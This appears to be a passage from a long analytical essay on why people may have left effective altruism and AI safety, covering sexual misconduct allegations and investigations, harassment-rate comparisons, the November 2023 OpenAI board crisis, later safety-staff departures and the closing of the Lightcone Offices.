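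A month after TIME's article, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (2023) drew on interviews with eight women from the overlapping circles of rationalists, EAs and AI safety researchers. Five of them said men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Some said women who reported abuse to the police or community mediators were ostracised while the men were protected. The two articles' totals can't be added together because Joseph and another AI researcher, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, appear in both.

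Some readers on the EA Forum objected that several of Bloomberg's cases were years old, concerned rationalists more than effective altruists, and had already led to bans that the article didn't mention. Others replied that journalists find only a small share of cases, because many women tell nobody or only a therapist. Both points are reasonable. The age of the cases also affects counts of departures, because any comparison that starts with the FTX collapse would miss a woman who left in 2018.

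### Cases with an admission or a finding

One of the older cases involved the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area non-profit that teaches rationalist methods. In 2018 two people accused a man who had volunteered and worked for CFAR of abusing them during their relationships with him. Both were 19 and he was about twice their age. They said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sexual scenarios.

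A CFAR committee responded by circulating a summary of its investigation into earlier claims against the accused man, which had largely cleared him and called him an ally of the organisation. After an outcry, CFAR apologised for its "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The case shows that an internal finding is weak evidence if the investigators regard the accused as a valuable colleague.

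Owen Cotton-Barratt acknowledged his past behaviour towards a woman and publicly apologised for it. He resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' British arm in February 2023, and the board had published a statement about his resignation by 20 February, 17 days after TIME's article appeared.

The allegations against Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, were mainly about abuse of power in the workplace. In late 2022, people on the EA Forum accused its leaders of toxic and abusive behaviour towards employees. One of the leaders denied this. The following March, a commenter complained that the leaders were still hiring effective altruists and controlling hundreds of thousands of dollars in funding. Another replied that several people were looking into the allegations, but that no governing body could force Nonlinear to do anything.

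In September 2023 an employee of Lightcone Infrastructure published an account based on interviews with two former Nonlinear workers. Their complaints included poor pay and intimidation. Nonlinear published a longer rebuttal that December, calling the claims false or misleading. The workers used pseudonyms, so outsiders can't tell whether they stayed in AI safety.

The best-documented case is also the most recent. In early 2026 Frances, a former CEA employee who had helped run the EA Global conferences, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment* on the EA Forum. In 2024 she was raped, in an incident unrelated to CEA or EA. That November a male colleague wrote a document that included a sexualised description of the rape, speculation about her mental health and an account of the two times he had asked her out. He sent it to human resources, CEA's chief executive, his manager and two other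 colleagues. Eventually at least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees had access to it.

Frances learned of the document only because a recipient told her about it informally. She contacted CEA's community health team, which handles misconduct in the wider movement. As she understood it, the team tried to help but was told to leave the matter to human resources. For about nine months, CEA took no steps to protect her. She often froze when she saw the colleague at the office and sometimes skipped lunch to avoid the cafeteria.

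She made a formal complaint in August 2025. In October, CEA told her that an outside lawyer had concluded the document was harassment. CEA proposed a no-contact order and suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes. But it would not temporarily bar the man from the conferences she organised, even though his attendance was optional, and she resigned.

Frances then appealed to CEA's board, which appointed a second outside investigator. He found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague left. CEA hired an experienced human resources manager and reached a settlement with Frances that let her write about what had happened. She couldn't tell whether CEA changed its response because of the investigator's report or because she had said she would go public. She pointed out that CEA had already rewritten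 its harassment policy once, after mishandling an earlier case that a victim had also made public.

CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, replied under her post and apologised for harm caused by people at CEA, including himself. He said the document was mainly a complaint about another colleague's behaviour, and that staff had focused on handling it confidentially and failed to recognise that the document itself was harmful. Frances answered that it was hardly a confidential complaint, since its author had sent it to five people and at least 11 eventually saw it.

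Investigators, not a court, made these findings, and Frances gave up her legal claims in the settlement. But two outside reviews and the chief executive's apology make this much firmer evidence than the allegations in the 2023 articles. The colleague circulated the document 21 months after TIME's article, so CEA had had time to improve how it handled harassment.

### What happened to the women who came forward

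The later careers of a few of the women are at least partly public. Some accounts overlap because several women spoke to more than one journalist or also wrote about their experiences.

| Person | Ties to the community | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonia Joseph | Moved away from EA, partly because of how it treated women | Continued working in AI |
| Keerthana Gopalakrishnan | No longer considered herself an effective altruist | AI researcher at Google Brain in March 2023 |
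| Lucretia (a pseudonym) | Left both EA and AI safety for a long time | Later returned to AI research |
| Anonymous woman interviewed by Bloomberg Businessweek | Lost job offers and invitations | Not public |
| Frances | Resigned from CEA and later distanced herself from EA | Found another job; her work at CEA was organising events |

Joseph had read EA blogs since she was 12 and had moved to the Bay Area to work on AI. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that she was still working in AI and trying to create a healthier research environment. She had left the community but not AI research, though the article doesn't make clear how much of her later work concerned safety.

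Gopalakrishnan had volunteered at EA conferences and attended meetups in San Francisco. In November 2022 she wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most access to funding and opportunities. She later removed the post because of the responses, which included a claim that the post was "net-negative for solving the problem". Neither article describes her as having worked on AI safety, so her disillusionment with EA can't be counted as a loss to that field.

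Lucretia, a pseudonymous AI researcher who had also spoken to TIME, wrote that she left EA and AI safety "completely for a long time". She had spent much of her teens reading the EA and rationalist forums. As an undergraduate she met a man who worked on AI safety and who, she alleges, harassed and abused her and others, using manuals on how to manipulate women. She came to associate his wish to control women with the field's aim of controlling advanced AI, and this made her hate AI safety. She wrote that other women had also left the field after similar experiences.

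Lucretia later reported the man to people in his community. By her account, he disputed her claims, told influential AI researchers that she was vindictive and mentally unwell, and paid for an investigation by a self-described "EA coach", who declared him innocent. A woman who took Lucretia's side had to stop raising money for her own company. Lucretia found a more welcoming AI research community elsewhere and planned to stay in the field. She said someone less passionate about AI might have left for good.

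Lucretia uses invented names for herself and the man she accuses, and doesn't name the woman who took her side, so readers can't check most of her account. If it is accurate, misconduct clearly drove her out of AI safety, though she later returned. But she seems to have left years before TIME's article, so the publicity of 2023 can't have caused her departure, and someone looking for a rise in resignations that year would miss it.

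Frances resigned from her job but at first stayed in the EA community, writing in her post that she still liked EA and was "still around". A few months later, in the comments under *EA sexual harassment*, she said she had been deliberately distancing herself from EA and was much happier. She had largely stopped going to in-person meetups and didn't know whether she would ever again take a job building the movement. By May 2026, she had partly left the community as well as her employer.

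Five women are far too few to estimate how often misconduct drives people out of the field. They are also self-selected, because telling such a story publicly takes time, confidence and usually some remaining connection to the subject. Someone who left AI safety for good has less reason to write on the EA Forum. But women with the worst experiences may be more willing than others to talk to journalists.

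### Exclusion and disillusionment

The anonymous woman interviewed by Bloomberg Businessweek said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. After she confronted him, she said, she lost job offers and speaking engagements, and AI events withdrew their invitations. Others in the community told her that such allegations harmed progress on AI safety. Losing these opportunities could have forced her out of the field even if she still believed AI was dangerous and was eager to work on it.

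Different things could have kept disillusioned and excluded researchers in the field. A disillusioned researcher might return if the community changed, or continue her work somewhere with no ties to it. An excluded researcher needs an employer or funder who will judge her work without consulting the people she accused. Reforming EA's leadership would not restore her cancelled job offers, at least not quickly.

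A satisfaction survey can detect disillusionment if disillusioned people still answer it, but it may miss exclusion entirely. A woman could rate EA's ideas highly and say she intends to stay, then fail to find work because someone has called her unstable. Employers' records would be little help. They would show that an offer fell through, but the employer could always say that its budget had changed or that it preferred another candidate.

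Disillusionment can affect far more people than exclusion, because anyone can read an article and decide that a community isn't for them. Exclusion mainly affects those who report abuse and their supporters, although it also discourages others from reporting. Frances wrote that many women in EA had told her about harassment they had never reported to CEA's community health team. If they had seen other women lose friends or work after complaining, they may have thought it safer not to report.

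Lucretia came to hate AI safety and later, by her account, faced retaliation when she reported the man. Frances resigned because CEA expected her to keep working alongside the man who had harassed her, though her resignation would look voluntary in an employer's records. She described conditions she found intolerable, rather than a loss of interest in EA's ideas. Studies of other workplaces have found that harassed women often change jobs, but they do not show how many leave their field.

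The rules for dealing with an accused person can also leave the accuser worse off. In 2023 readers of *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, a forum post by Catherine of CEA's community health team, asked whether the team was more lenient towards people whose work it considered valuable. The team replied that it would not want someone at CEA's events, however valuable their work, if it had good reason to think they had committed a serious offence such as assault. It had made about five exceptions in seven years, for example when the victim didn't want action or the assault had happened long ago and the person no longer seemed dangerous.

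For minor or poorly documented complaints, the team might advise against giving someone an opportunity if the decision was already borderline. If the organisers or grantmakers thought the person had a lot to offer, the team would try to reduce the risk, perhaps by speaking to him or having someone else do part of the project. When the concern was only about how someone behaved in person, the team generally did not try to block research funding or other remote work.

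One argument for banning a man from conferences is that it protects the people there while he could continue his research career from home. But a woman who stayed away from the same conferences to avoid his friends would miss the chance to meet employers, and because no one had banned her, no record would show that loss.

### How common is misconduct?

If EA were unusually dangerous for women, misconduct might explain the absence of many researchers. *EA sexual harassment*, posted in May 2026, is the main attempt to compare EA with other communities. It questions the widespread belief on the EA Forum that EA is unusually bad. It starts from a 2022 post by Julia Wise, which described about 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's community health team had handled the previous year, and counts between three and six that clearly involved sexual misconduct.

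He estimated that the community had between 4,700 and 10,000 members. Three cases among 10,000 people is 0.03%, and six among 4,700 is about 0.13%. He compared this range with reports at Harvard, Stanford and MIT, which handle sexual harassment complaints under a law called Title IX. He also looked at a survey of American working women and a survey of blog readers that someone had mentioned on the forum.

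| Figure | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's community health team, 2021 | Reports that clearly involved sexual misconduct, by the post's count | 0.03–0.13% of the community |
| Harvard, Stanford and MIT | Incidents disclosed to the university | 0.6–2% a year |
| Harvard, Stanford and MIT | Formal investigations | 0.09–0.17% a year |
| Survey of American working women, 2024 | Women who had experienced sexual harassment during their careers | 35% |
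| Blog readers, 2018 | EA women who had ever experienced sexual harassment at work | 18% |

The author argued from these figures that there was no good evidence that EA was worse than comparable communities. He said if he saw the same data about another community, he would think it was probably better than most. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong.

The number of reports depends on both how often harassment happens and how often people report it. If 50 of the 1,000 women in one community are harassed in a year and 40% of them report it, there will be 20 reports. If 100 of the 1,000 women in another community are harassed but only 5% of them report it, there will be five. The second community would look safer because it had a quarter as many reports, even though harassment was twice as common there.

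The author recognised the problem and gave an example from his own university, Durham. Its rate of reported sexual assault rose to one of the highest in Britain for several years because the university had made assault easier to report. So a low number of reports to CEA could mean either that harassment is rare or that women don't think reporting it is worthwhile.

Universities also collect reports more thoroughly. A student may tell a member of staff in her residence hall, who then has to pass the report on. Someone harassed by a colleague at an EA organisation might tell only her manager, and CEA might never hear of it. One critic first suggested multiplying the EA figure by around 300 to account for complaints made elsewhere and for EA's smaller share of women. After some discussion, the critic seemed to accept a much lower multiplier, which the author summarised as 2 to 20. A multiplier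 of 20 would give a rate of roughly 0.6–2.6%, about the same as the disclosure rates at the three universities.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that it counts many effective altruists who only donate money or read the forum. They have little chance of being harassed by another effective altruist, while Harvard students spend most of the year around one another. If only 1,500 effective altruists regularly met in person, the same three to six cases would give a rate of 0.2–0.4%.

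A woman who had attended about ten EA conferences wrote that men had hit on her at more than half of them, for instance by sending flirtatious messages through the conference app or turning professional meetings into personal conversations. She couldn't recall this happening at around 20 professional conferences outside EA. She reported none of the EA incidents, partly because each seemed minor and partly because EA is both a social scene and a professional network, so she wasn't sure what was allowed. These incidents, spread over several years, were at least as numerous as the sexual misconduct cases the author counted for the whole community in 2021.

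Other women reported better experiences. One who worked in Washington said that men had groped her at work events there and that she had come to see dealing with it as part of the job. When something similar happened at an EA-connected AI policy event, she found the organisers much more helpful than she expected. Another, a longtime effective altruist, had dealt with harassment both inside and outside EA and guessed that EA was better than average. She worried that exaggerating the danger would make women unnecessarily afraid of the community.

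Surveys avoid the reporting problem because they include people who never complained, but they usually ask about a much longer period. The working women in the 2024 survey described their whole careers, and the author converted their answers into an annual rate of about 1–5%. Dividing 35% by a 35-year career would give 1% a year, while a seven-year career would give 5%. This rate is a rough guess at how many women experience harassment in a given year, and it can't be compared directly with how many contact a complaints office.

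The 2018 survey covered readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. Among the women who answered, 99 identified as effective altruists (EAs) and 270 did not. Of the EA women, 18% had at some point experienced sexual harassment at work, compared with 20% of the others. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. EA men were also slightly less likely than other men to admit to sexually harassing someone.

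None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 99 women in the EA group, the difference at work could plausibly be anything from 11 points lower to 7 points higher. The questions also covered harassment anywhere, so a woman harassed at a restaurant job before she had heard of EA would count towards the EA figure.

Among the women in California, where the Bay Area community is, effective altruists were more likely than the others to have experienced harassment. They were also younger and more often bisexual or polyamorous. Adjusting for sexuality and polyamory didn't remove the difference, but the analysis didn't adjust for age, and the groups were very small. The blogger who ran the survey wasn't sure anything could be concluded from it either way.

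Some people thought the comparison was irrelevant. Frances argued that an event organiser should spend her time making her own events safer, whether or not other events are just as bad. She also pointed out that effective altruists don't judge their giving by how much the average person donates. The longtime effective altruist who thought EA was better than average replied that the comparison still matters to a woman deciding whether to join, because avoiding EA won't make her safer if the alternatives are worse.

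A CEA study of the experiences of women and gender minorities could have provided better evidence. It began in December 2022, after women had described bad experiences on the forum. Catherine's team planned to combine survey answers, conference feedback and the reports it received, and said it was open to finding either a serious problem or a fairly small one. The announcement didn't promise to publish the results, and a reader soon asked whether the community would see any of the data.

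CEA does not appear to have published any findings from the study, and results from the separate 2023 survey on sexual harassment seem to be unpublished too. Nobody who replied to the 2026 post cited findings from either. The EA Survey did show that women and other respondents who were not men were less satisfied with the community than men, but its results didn't include how many had experienced harassment.

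Social events around AI companies continue to attract scrutiny. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *California Tech Elite and OnlyFans Star Linked to 'Default Consent' Sex Parties* covered an unverified allegation of assault at a private party and concerns that such parties could put professional pressure on women in AI.

Even without a reliable rate of harassment, a rough calculation can indicate how many people might leave AI safety because they were harassed themselves. Stephen McAleese counted 363 people in the field in 2022. If 29% were women, as in that year's EA Survey, the field had about 105 women. At the rate estimated for American workplaces, 1–5% a year, between one and five of them would have experienced harassment each year.

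If all five left, the field would lose about 1.4% of its people, which would be impossible to see in the available headcounts, but nearly 5% of its women. After five such years, about a quarter of the original women would have gone. The true number could be lower, because many women stay after being harassed, or higher, because people in AI safety often live and socialise with their colleagues. The calculation also leaves out women who were never harassed but decided not to apply after reading about those who were.

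## The OpenAI board crisis and the departures that followed

Critics accused effective altruists of using their seats on OpenAI's board to nearly wreck the company, though nobody accused them of fraud or harassment in the affair. The affair could be worse than FTX for people doing safety work inside AI companies, because their own colleagues' jobs and shares had been at risk.

### Five days in November 2023

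On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI had six directors. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company. The others were its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who heads the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. That day, these four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. A majority required all four votes, so any one of them could have blocked the decisions.

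OpenAI announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three researchers were leaving too. One of them was Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI, so the board probably couldn't count on the support of everyone who worked on safety.

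Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would not survive unless Altman came back. In sworn testimony from October 2025, posted on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Her answer was defensible in theory, because OpenAI's non-profit board owed its duty to humanity and not to investors, but it was bound to alarm the employees.

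Sutskever also recalled a call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea but thought the other directors, especially Toner, were much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They may have been loyal to him, but they also had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He changed sides and signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and he later testified that he did so to save the company.

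Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Taylor and Summers hired a law firm to investigate. OpenAI summarised the findings in March 2024, saying that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

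### The dispute over EA's part

Commentators blamed EA before the crisis was over. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) said that three directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) had "deep ties" to EA and that a fourth, Sutskever, held views on AI that were sympathetic to the movement. Semafor argued that EA was detached from practical expertise, and cited an early report that the board had not consulted lawyers or communications staff before acting.

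Some investors and executives were harsher. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among the first to invest in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The week before, he had told a conference that people worried too much about how OpenAI was structured. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quotes Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just burned $80 billion. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) He was right to say "if", since hardly anyone outside the boardroom knew the board's reasons.

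The journalist Garrison Lovely, himself an effective altruist, replied to Semafor the next day in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* He agreed that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to EA, and that OpenAI had therefore been wrong to tell a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists. But he found very little connecting D'Angelo to the movement, and none of the longtime effective altruists he asked considered him one of them. Lovely responded to the claim about Sutskever by pointing out that Alan Turing had also worried about superintelligent machines. He added that Semafor had not disclosed that Sam Bankman-Fried was once Semafor's largest outside investor.

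The table sets the ties that Semafor and Lovely described beside what the directors later said under oath.

| Director | Ties to EA | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Formerly worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded her think tank; 87 mentions on the EA Forum | Testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns |
| Tasha McCauley | On the board of Effective Ventures; 24 mentions on the EA Forum | Testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman said |
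| Adam D'Angelo | Worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and sits on the board of his company Asana; no mentions on the EA Forum | "Most likely" asked Sutskever to write a memo, according to Sutskever |
| Ilya Sutskever | Shares EA's concern about advanced AI | Wrote the memo and wanted Altman dismissed |

The 52-page memo began with accusations that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email. He testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. At one point he had also supported removing Toner, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic.

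An EA plot is therefore unlikely, since the man who wrote the case against Altman and the one who probably asked him to write it had the weakest ties to the movement. Toner's account is similar. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her testimony that the board had no single cause for acting and was responding to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

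Whether the accusations were fair is a separate question. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, accused him under oath of telling different people opposite things. But most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted he had believed her without checking with the other people involved. Her testimony and his memo are therefore closer to one source than two. Altman denied being dishonest.

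They testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case did not depend on whether Altman had misled his board in 2023.

EA may still have influenced how the board reacted. A director who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has more reason to act when the chief executive seems evasive, and one of the memo's accusations concerned a safety review for a new model. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that she had doubted the board's control over the company when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The board also needed both her vote and Toner's. EA helps explain why they took the warnings so seriously, though the warnings came from inside the company.

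Semafor's argument about inexperience was stronger. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board lacked experience "in board matters". But EA is a weak explanation for that inexperience too, since D'Angelo and Sutskever were both senior executives at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded.

Some people also suspected that other effective altruists had directed the board from outside. In the 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy and about the marriage between its former head, Holden Karnofsky, and Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link and offered no evidence of outside direction. *What evidence is there for (or against) theories*, a LessWrong post written by an effective altruist about two months after the crisis, complained that the EA and rationalist communities had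 done surprisingly little to re-examine what happened. The post described the simplest account, that the directors had acted on their own, as convincing but incomplete.

For someone deciding whether to stay associated with EA, it may have mattered less whether effective altruists had tried to destroy OpenAI than whether colleagues believed they had. People in the AI industry had two years to get used to that idea before the sworn testimony came out, and the stigma could last even if the accusation was mostly wrong.

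### The first people to pull back

The donor Jaan Tallinn, the most prominent early doubter, told Semafor during the crisis that it had exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive for the good of humanity, but when it used that power, employees and Microsoft reversed the decision within days.

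Tallinn was questioning a way of running companies, which does not amount to any of the five steps of withdrawal. He did not renounce EA or stop funding AI safety, and he later helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. If voluntary arrangements can't restrain AI companies, someone worried about AI has more reason to work on laws that can.

Toner and McCauley, the two directors with the closest ties to EA, lost their seats on OpenAI's board but continued to argue for AI safety in public. In May 2024 they came to a similar conclusion in *The Economist*, writing that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make profits and that governments should regulate AI. Toner also kept her job at the Georgetown think tank.

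The crisis seems to have had little effect on ordinary effective altruists. Only 4% of those who explained their dissatisfaction in the supplementary survey called the crisis a very important reason for it.

### The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in the following year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told a reporter that August that it had gone from about 30 people to about 16 working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. This was one former employee's estimate, but it would mean a loss of nearly half the staff in that area.

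The table shows six of the best-known departures. Sutskever and Campbell explained theirs under oath, and the others did so in public posts or interviews.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Stated reason | Next work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Had lost confidence that the company would handle AGI responsibly | Forecasting and safety research at a non-profit he founded |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Had "a big new vision" that suited a new company | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
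| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Safety had taken second place to new products | Safety research at Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Wanted to concentrate on making AI systems behave as intended, and on hands-on research | Anthropic, then another AI start-up in 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish | Policy research in the non-profit sector |
| Rosie Campbell | End of 2024 | OpenAI was dissolving her team | A non-profit studying the possible welfare of AI systems |

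None of the six gave EA or the rationalist community as a reason for leaving. Leike and Kokotajlo blamed the company's leadership. Campbell said the company was becoming less interested in research and more interested in products. Schulman said he was not leaving over any lack of support for safety research.

At least four of the six went straight into other AI safety work. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and continued much the same research he had led at OpenAI. These moves reduced OpenAI's safety staff without reducing the number of people in the field.

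Sutskever is harder to classify. His new company has safety in its name, but when a lawyer asked him about its purpose, he said it was to do "a new and different kind of research". If he is mainly trying to build superintelligence, he may have left AI safety work, though he wouldn't describe it that way. Campbell's new field is more about harm to AI systems than harm caused by them, so she has probably left AI safety in the narrower sense.

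Campbell's account also comes closest to linking a departure with the board crisis. She testified that she worried because the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". But she stayed for another year, and left after OpenAI told her it was dissolving AGI Readiness, the team on which she studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. OpenAI offered members of the team other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. The company had already broken up its other main long-term safety team, Superalignment, in May, after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

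Her case suggests how the crisis may have led to departures without anyone turning against EA. The old board included two people who took catastrophic risk seriously and were willing to overrule the chief executive. After they left, safety staff had fewer allies if they disagreed with Altman, and some may have concluded that they could do more elsewhere. But OpenAI was growing rapidly and selling more products before the board acted, and Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year. Some of these people would probably have resigned even without the crisis.

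The careers of six well-known people can't show what happened to the rest, because famous researchers can choose between employers, and a junior colleague who joined a trading firm probably wouldn't have announced it.

### Resignations in protest at AI itself

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 for a different reason. He feared that the company would have to cut corners as the race intensified, although he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had no complaint about effective altruists or rationalists. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" reached more than 100 million people overnight.

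Coxon had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pre-training, the stage at which a model is trained on huge amounts of data. He had never worked in AI safety. He considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic but decided that this too "felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* Before resigning he consulted Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was the right decision.

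After resigning, he moved closer to the field. He testified about AI before New York City Council, and by November he planned to work for a non-profit, perhaps on safety research, though he thought only political action could slow the companies down in time. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that he had also promised the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations. He had first said he would keep what he called "blood money", but changed his mind after people mocked him online.

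Other people at Anthropic shared Coxon's fears and stayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff members publicly endorsed his view that the companies might be heading for catastrophe. In Hirschman's terms, they chose voice rather than exit. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued for both. He wanted employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out, partly because companies fear that a bad reputation will make hiring harder. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, so an employee who quit on his advice would be leaving with encouragement from within the EA community.

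David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI a month later is more like the departures of 2024, because he had led the writing of the safety reports that the company published with its major launches. He, too, was complaining about companies. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and learning from the results had worked for chatbots but was too careless for AI agents that act in the world. He wanted the kind of backup protections that airports and nuclear power stations have, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson describing himself as joining "a parade of former colleagues".

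Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' designs to an outside safety researcher and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI said it had not punished them for raising concerns. The three disputed its account and said they had never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. The dismissals involved no scandal in EA, but they removed three people who had spent their last months at the company pressing for more cooperation on safety.

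## People and organisations that publicly cut ties

The safety researchers who left OpenAI mostly complained about OpenAI. Other people have publicly criticised EA or the rationalist community and explained why they were pulling away. Few of them blamed a scandal alone, apart from the women who wrote about misconduct. Most of those who worked on AI safety kept doing so.

### Written accounts of leaving

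An AI safety researcher who had once identified as an effective altruist wrote on the EA Forum that "EA-adjacent" was now more accurate. The researcher denied that FTX or worries about public relations played any part, cited philosophical disagreements, and thanked EA donors for supporting the research. Someone worried about their reputation might give the same explanation, since admitting the worry would look bad. But one reader guessed that being openly an effective altruist doesn't benefit most established safety researchers, so anyone with real reservations has little reason to keep the name.

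Sonia Joseph and the pseudonymous Lucretia, who both described misconduct, left the community, though Joseph kept working in AI and Lucretia later came back to it. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of CEA, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2023 that she had never been clear how anyone could tell whether their work made AI safer, and that people deferred to high-status members who said it was vital. She had left her job in 2019, so the FTX scandal can't have been the reason, though it may have added to her later disillusionment.

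Others left partly because they thought EA had become too interested in AI and the far future. *Why I'm leaving*, a farewell post on the EA Forum, objects that speculative research had displaced the concrete projects that first made EA attractive. It also says that questionable people were using the community's openness to promote their views. Its writer gave up the forum and the label but planned to continue donating, and didn't mention ever having worked on AI. Another forum member felt that the community they had enjoyed lasted only from about 2015 to 2018. They complained that artificial general intelligence had taken over EA, citing 80,000 Hours and William MacAskill, who had both turned almost entirely to the subject.

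These accounts are a poor sample of everyone who left. Researchers who lost interest have little reason to write a farewell post, and those who depend on EA-linked donors have reason to keep quiet. The accounts therefore can't show that most people who left the community kept working on AI safety.

### The Lightcone Offices

The most detailed account is *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), by two people who had been building the community for years. Lightcone Infrastructure opened the offices in August 2021 as a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and on EA or rationalist projects. In January 2023 Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, and his colleague Ben Pace told users that the offices would close in March. They later published the messages in which they had explained why.

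Rent cost about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. Including staff time, the offices cost roughly $1.4 million a year. Between 500 and 600 people had used them, including guests and partygoers, and more than 100 had more or less permanent access. The organisations FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. Many participants in the MATS training programme worked there for two and a half months at a time.

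Habryka had supported the offices because he assumed that the people in and around EA, the rationalist community and AI safety were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If so, helping them grow was one of the best things he could do. He had begun to doubt this before FTX failed, and the collapse gave his doubts "a substantial boost". By January he thought the chance that he was doing harm was too high to justify the effort and money.

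Habryka had written down many of his earlier doubts in October 2022, the month before the collapse, and most were about AI. He feared that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer, would make dangerous systems look safe and bring much more money into AI. He also thought that people worried about advanced AI had done a large share of the work bringing it closer, and that much safety research was hard to distinguish from research to make AI more capable.

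Some of Habryka's complaints were about the social scene. Influential people had privately asked him to remove or discourage LessWrong posts on subjects such as whether OpenAI took safety seriously. He regretted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices. Several people he had considered promising now wanted to stay away from the Berkeley scene, and some told him they thought more clearly at a distance from it. So some people were already cutting ties with the community before FTX collapsed, though not necessarily giving up their research. Habryka also wondered whether he was just rationalising his dislike of a community that had become more professional.

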